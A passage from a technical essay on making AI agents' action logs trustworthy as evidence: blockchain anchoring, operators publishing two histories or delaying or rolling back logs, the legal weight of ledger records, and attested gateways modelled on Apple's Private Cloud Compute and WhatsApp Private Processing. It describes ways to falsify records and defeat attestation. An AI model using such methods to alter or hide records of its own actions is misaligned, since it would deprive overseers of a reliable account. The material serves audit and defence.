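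The paper concedes that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who already have a contract. The software company and its client do, so they could name a timestamping authority in one clause, and the client could keep the timestamp tokens.

### Publishing two histories and revealing one

A timestamp proves that a document existed, but not that its contents are true. Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague said in an online chat. If that person had foreseen the dispute, they could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat and later produced whichever one suited them.

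An operator can do the same. At 9.50 the company doesn't yet know whether the engineer's emails will support a claim of approval, so it prepares two logs and publishes a value for each log from a separate address.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the deletion | none | client's engineer |
| Published value | 71d0 | 0fa9 |
| Sent from | Address A | Address B |
| Time on the blockchain | 9.52 | 9.52 |
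| Inclusion proof | Passes | Passes |

In September the company hands over the second log and never mentions address A. Anyone can create any number of addresses, and nothing connects A with the company. On the cheaper network, the extra history costs another $2.30 per 100,000 events. The paper's perfect score for catching second histories does not cover this case, because the researchers published only one of the two histories.

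As a defence, the company declares its address before the agent starts work. The contract with the client could name address A, and values from any other address would then not count. If the company publishes two values from A for the same batch, then under the design the earlier one counts and the later one is treated as evidence of misconduct. The company can still publish a false history from A, but it has to choose one version of each batch while the batch is recent.

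The paper suggests, for example, announcing the address in a signed statement. This is enough only if outsiders received the statement in time, because the company could sign two statements as easily as it could write two logs.

OpenTimestamps is weaker in this respect. Its servers combine everyone's digests in one tree, so nobody can count how many versions an operator submitted. This makes it a poor way to prove that a document had no competing versions, though it is still a good way to prove that the document is old.

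A smaller gap remains even if the company declares an address. The company could put both versions of the deletion event into the same batch, under one published value, and later produce an inclusion proof for either. The paper's verification steps would accept both. An auditor can prevent this by asking for every record in the batch and checking that each number appears once and that the hash chain is unbroken. The records don't contain the events' confidential contents, so the company has little excuse to refuse.

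The address depends on a private key. Ethereum-type networks normally use ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, the kind of scheme that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe. If the scheme is unsafe, a forger could publish values in the company's name, or the company could disown values it had published. Batches already on the blockchain would be safer, because the earlier value takes precedence.

### Late values, lost contents and missing events

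The company could also wait to publish until it has decided what to say. If it normally publishes every five minutes but doesn't publish the value for the deletion until three in the afternoon, the blockchain shows the delay but not the reason. A network failure is a plausible reason, since the agent keeps working while the recorder cannot publish. Many layer-2 networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, although users can generally bypass it by submitting transactions directly to Ethereum.

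Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that someone outside the company has to notice the delay. The client could run a simple program that sends an alert when a value is late, and the contract could require the company to hand over its unpublished records immediately. Without that requirement, the client would have little more than a suspicious gap.

A published value also cannot restore a lost log. If the company loses the contents of an event or destroys the key, the 32 bytes on the blockchain prove only that the company committed to something. The client should therefore receive the encrypted contents as the recorder writes them and arrange for a third party to hold the keys. This would preserve the evidence without letting the client read everything.

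The right to erasure makes this harder. Anyone with the batch key can derive an event's key again after it is destroyed, so the company would have to destroy the batch key and re-encrypt or separately protect what it wants to keep.

The more basic limit is that anchoring cannot prove a record was accurate when it was captured. Brömme distinguishes the integrity of an anchored record from the authenticity of its capture. A compromised recorder could suppress a real message between agents and anchor a harmless one in its place, and the substitute would still have a valid proof of integrity.

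The links between batches reveal a missing batch, but not an action that bypassed the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a gateway running chip-attested software would make such a bypass harder, but they have not built this gateway.

Brömme recommends signing events at their source, dividing responsibility for the recorder and monitoring it independently. Splitting the signing key between several holders helps only if they are independent of each other, since one organisation could otherwise control all the shares. Brömme also proposes checking the log regularly and anchoring the results of each check, but these checks can test whether the log is complete only by comparing it with an independent source.

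### What the law grants ledger records

Some legal systems make it easier to use ledger records as evidence. Under the European Union's regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, a court may not reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks the official status that the regulation calls "qualified". If a ledger is qualified, the court presumes that its records are intact and in the correct chronological order.

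Only a qualified trust service provider, a company that a national authority has approved and supervises, can run a qualified ledger. In December 2025, the European Commission set the technical standards in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531. Users must sign their records with keys backed by qualified certificates. The provider must link the records with SHA-256 or an equally strong hash function and keep its own signing keys in certified hardware.

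An ordinary public blockchain does not meet these conditions because no particular party runs it, which is also why it is attractive as neutral ground. An operator that wants the presumption has to use a supervised intermediary, which the Agent Flight Recorder was meant to make unnecessary. The same regulation presumes that a qualified timestamp shows the correct date and time, so a token from a qualified authority may carry more weight in a European court than an Ethereum transaction.

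Vermont's statute, by contrast, requires no approved provider. The Vermont General Assembly's *Blockchain enabling* defines a blockchain as a decentralised ledger secured by cryptography, and makes a record registered in one self-authenticating if a qualified person provides a written declaration under oath. Under the bill's wording in CoinDesk's *Vermont is Close to Passing a Law That Would Make Blockchain Records*, the opponent must then produce evidence that the record or its date is not authentic. The presumption of authenticity does not extend to the truth of the contents.

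For an agent log, the declaration could come from the company's own employee, as under the federal rules. Whether the statute covers a log at all is also debatable when only its digest is on the blockchain, since the log itself is not registered anywhere. If the statute does cover such a log, the client in the deletion case would have to produce evidence against the second history, and might not know that the first history exists.

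Chinese courts look more closely at how the evidence reached the ledger. In 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, accepted blockchain evidence in a copyright case. A third-party service had captured the infringing web page and published digests of the material on two blockchains. The court examined the digests, the service's independence from the claimant, and how the service had captured the page.

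The Supreme People's Court took a similar approach in its 2021 rules for online litigation. If data matches what is on the blockchain, a court may find that nobody altered it after it was uploaded, unless there is sufficient evidence to the contrary. If a party gives evidence or reasons to think the data was already false when uploaded, the court must examine that separately. It can also consider whether the party offering the data shares an interest with the service that stored it.

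## Attested hardware and public software logs: two private AI services

Remote attestation can show which software wrote a log, which anchoring the log cannot do. A chip signs a statement of which program a computer has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks it. Two AI services already depend on remote attestation. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, and Private Processing gives WhatsApp users AI help with their messages on Meta's servers. The companies built both services to keep users' data private, even from themselves. The same method could make it harder for an operator to tamper with an agent's recorder.

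### What the phone checks before it sends anything

Both services run their software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that a computer's own administrator should not be able to read or change. Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last revised in October 2026, the process works roughly like this:

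1. A server loads the software, and its AMD processor computes a digest of it, called the measurement.
2. The phone connects and sends a new random number.
3. The server creates a fresh pair of keys for this connection.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and digests covering the new public key and the random number.
5. The server sends the phone this report, AMD's certificates for the processor's key, and signatures from Cloudflare showing that it has logged the software.
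6. The phone follows the certificates up to AMD's root key, which the WhatsApp app already contains. It also checks the random number, Cloudflare's signatures and a list of withdrawn software.
7. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the messages so that only the protected software can read them.

Suppose the approved program has the measurement 61af, and Meta adds a line of code that copies messages elsewhere. The modified program's measurement is e09b. The processor will sign e09b, because it signs whatever it measures, but the phone will not connect unless Cloudflare has also logged e09b.

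Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the service of the same name (PCC) in 2024. The user's device makes a similar check, encrypting a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log.

### Who runs the logs and holds the keys

Apple's documents name no outside operator for PCC's software log. Apple also designs the chip, certifies each server's key and approves the software. In its own data centres, it therefore fills almost every role that a sceptic would want separate parties to fill. However, a third-party observer monitors the checks on new servers, and Apple publishes quarterly reports by an independent auditor on how it sets up and protects the servers. The first report covers the period to July 2025. The auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

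In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For parts that someone could misuse to steal data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

| | PCC at Apple | PCC at Google | Private Processing |
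|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the machines? | Apple | Google | Meta |
| Whose keys vouch for the hardware? | Apple's | Those of Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Those of AMD and NVIDIA |
| Who approves the software? | Apple | Apple | Meta |
| Who runs the software log? | Apple | Apple | Cloudflare |
| What can researchers inspect? | All production software | All production software | Programs, but not models or system prompts |

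Private Processing nominally has more separation, but its log is weaker than a Certificate Transparency log. Meta acknowledges that it is a simple log maintained by a third party, not a Merkle tree. The phone relies on Cloudflare's signature, so Cloudflare could in principle sign a program for Meta without listing it. The security company Trail of Bits noted this reliance on a single honest party in its audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, but gave it its lowest severity rating. That rating seems fair, since Cloudflare has little to gain from helping Meta cheat.

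Researchers have better access to PCC than to Meta's service. Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it, and supplies tools for running a version of the software on a Mac. Software can still handle requests for weeks before outsiders see it. Meta releases its programs only to "eligible researchers", and may hold some back, typically for up to 90 days, while suppliers fix security flaws.

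Meta's models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) strongly influence what the AI does. Meta keeps them private but logs their digests. If a court ordered Meta to produce the prompt in use on a certain day, an expert could check it against the log.

In both cases, the company being checked also writes the checking software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes a design for protecting traffic between agents and models, points out that a guarantee can be no stronger than the verifier's software and the protected program. Meta writes the WhatsApp app, so someone who wants evidence against Meta needs another way to check.

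### Which program ran, and what it did

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program behaves well. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed this with two small servers that resized photographs. One kept nothing, while the other kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly. They put both programs on the approved list, and across 27 photographs both servers passed the same checks and returned identical files.

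The test did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. But the result would hold for any system that checks only whether a program is on a list. The public log still helps, because the two programs have different measurements and Apple would have to publish both. Researchers could then find the extra code, but only if they inspected the second program.

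Neither service is meant to keep a record of what its AI did. PCC deletes a user's data after answering, and Private Processing does not retain messages after a session. This protects privacy but leaves each company without a transcript to produce in a dispute.

WhatsApp users can keep their own record by turning on a feature that is off by default. It produces a report containing the request, the AI's response, the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature. Cloudflare numbers its signatures in sequence, so a researcher could compare a user's report with the public log and find a program that Cloudflare had signed but not listed.

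The report also shows any web searches, which are the closest thing in Private Processing to an agent's tool calls. The AI can make up to five searches per prompt, and each query leaves the protected area in plain text.

However, the report is weak evidence of what was said in a conversation. The processor's signature covers the software and the connection key but not the messages, so a user could change the AI's answer in an exported copy without invalidating the signature. The report also shows the latest available version of each message, which may differ from what the AI read if someone edited the message afterwards.

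*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to tie the signature to the conversation. A small program wrapped around the agent gives the chip a digest of the input and the response, which the chip signs together with the program's measurement. Nobody could then change the answer unnoticed. But the chip produces this proof only on request, so an operator could request proofs only for good answers.

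Apple already uses PCC to produce evidence about photographs. In Apple Reference Image, the iPhone's camera sensor signs the raw photograph with its own key. PCC then checks the signature, turns the raw data into a viewable picture and obtains a final signature for it. The sensor's key provides some evidence that the camera captured the picture, because the signing starts where the light is recorded. For an agent, the comparable place to start signing would be wherever it sends its commands.

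### A gateway that every tool call must pass

Suppose the client in the deletion case hosts the "orders" database itself, and the software company's agent can reach it only through a gateway. The gateway runs in a protected area on the company's server.

1. The client's expert reads the gateway's code, builds the program and notes its measurement, c4d8.
2. The gateway starts and creates a signing key inside the protected area. The chip signs a report linking the matching public key to c4d8.
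3. The client checks the report and sends the gateway the database password, encrypted so that neither the company nor the agent can read it.
4. The agent asks to delete "orders". The gateway looks for an approval signed by the client's engineer and finds none.
5. It writes a numbered record with "Approval: none", adds it to a hash chain, signs it and sends the new head to the client.
6. It blocks the command or forwards it, depending on the rules in its code.

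The company has the machine but not the signing key. To make the gateway write "Approval: client's engineer", it would need either the engineer's signature or a different program, and a different program would not have received the password.

Keeping the password only inside the gateway also makes the record more complete, because every command that uses it must pass through the code that writes the records. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) relies on the same principle. Its signing component must sign every call that needs a credential, and it records each call as it allows or refuses it. Each call carries the current head of the chain, so every service the agent contacts receives a copy of that head. A regular signed "heartbeat" reveals when someone has switched the component off.

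*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against a signed statement of what the agent may do, and logs both refusals and permissions. But without attestation, the operator could replace such a gateway with an altered copy that held the same key.

As with Sello, the gateway would still miss actions on the company's own machines. If the agent's own software reports such an action, *Agent Authenticator* labels the record as coming from that software. The gateway also handles only the request and the reply, so it cannot confirm that the database did what its reply says.

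Because the operator also controls the gateway's environment, it could shut the gateway down after the deletion and restart it from a saved copy of the log that ends just before the deletion. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that protected programs that store data must guard against such rollbacks. Here, the log heads that the client already holds would expose the rollback.

The operator might also try to change the clock. To counter this, Private Processing combines a counter in the AMD processor, which the host machine cannot influence, with an authenticated time from the network. A gateway that did the same would timestamp each action without relying on the operator. METR's investigators lacked such timestamps for most of the actions in OpenAI's transcripts.

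*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting protected hardware to the systems that run agents' models as a significant engineering challenge. Companies already run large models this way in PCC and Private Processing. A gateway is easier to run on protected hardware because the model can stay outside it, and a smaller program is easier to review.

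### Flaws in software that passes the check

A program can have the right measurement and still contain a serious flaw. The measurement covers what the computer loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a bug.

The attestation process can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' audit lists 28 findings about Private Processing. One was that the AI models did not verify the attestation of NVIDIA's chips, a check that Meta's current white paper includes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes others. The attestation report originally contained no random number from the phone, so the phone could not tell whether the report was new. The phone could also mistake a server with old, vulnerable firmware for an updated one. It now reads the firmware version from AMD's signed certificate, which compromised firmware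 cannot forge.

These findings are a good argument for outside audits, but inspecting the software is still hard. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not reproduce Meta's software images by building them from source code and getting the same measurement, and rated this a high-severity problem. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, report that PCC has no reproducible builds either, and that Apple publishes only part of the source code.

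The researchers also found that the live service did not always behave as its published code suggested. The code includes a check of the signature on an access token, but the service still answered when they replaced that signature with zeros, so the check appears to be switched off. This flaw did not give outsiders access, because a request still needed another valid token. But an expert witness who had read only the source code would have given incorrect testimony about how the service worked.

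A company may have good reasons to keep its gateway's code secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated security tests on the code inside protected hardware. The chip signs the results along with a digest of the code, and a second signed statement links that code to the finished program. The client learns, without seeing the code, that the running program passed the tests. This proves only what the tests cover. Imamura's prototype ran a tool that scans Python code for security problems, and such a tool would not detect a gateway that left out approvals.

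### The chip maker and the machine room

Attestation lets the client rely less on the operator, but more on the chip maker. Whoever holds AMD's root key can certify a processor that does not exist, which would let unprotected software anywhere pass as protected. AMD has little reason to do this for one of its customers. With PCC in Apple's own data centres, the chip maker and the operator are the same company, so the hardware adds no independent party. The Google version is better in this respect because attesting its most sensitive parts requires two vendors.

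The operator also has physical access to the servers. Research published in 2025 showed that someone with such access can extract the keys that sign a server's attestation reports. A person with such a key could sign a report for any software.

AMD (2025) responded that it plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a security specialist named Moore objects that physical access is "the entire point". His objection is especially strong when the hardware is used to provide evidence, because the person with access to the server may be the one under suspicion. Still, the chip makers are entitled to define what they sell, and their products make remote attacks much harder.

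Meta told the same publication that its protections would stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers. It didn't say which protections it meant, but its white paper describes a public list of authorised machines, and a key taken from a chip elsewhere would not belong to a machine on that list. The list is a sensible defence against outsiders, but it does little against Meta, which owns the listed machines and decides which ones to add.

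Meta's white paper also puts joint attacks by its own insiders and its hardware suppliers out of scope, on the ground that defeating attestation would require the two to collude. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the attacks in the 2025 research, which defeated attestation without help from the chip makers.

Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker may get hold of a server. It photographs each server's components before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and routes requests so that an attacker cannot direct a chosen user to a compromised machine. The routing protects privacy well because a captured server receives only a small, random share of requests. It would not protect an agent's log, since all the records that matter may pass through one gateway.

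The software company could instead run the gateway on a cloud provider's machines, much as Apple now runs some of PCC on Google's. The company would then need the provider's help to access the hardware. The client could go further and host the gateway itself. It would then have little need for attestation, but the company might want attestation to guard against the client falsifying the record.

Attestation reports also become less reliable with age, because anyone who later extracts a chip's key can backdate one. Weak cryptography would have a similar effect, and Private Processing's connection keys use P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects are no longer safe. The client should therefore have an outside party timestamp each attestation report on the day it arrives, along with the first head of the gateway's log.
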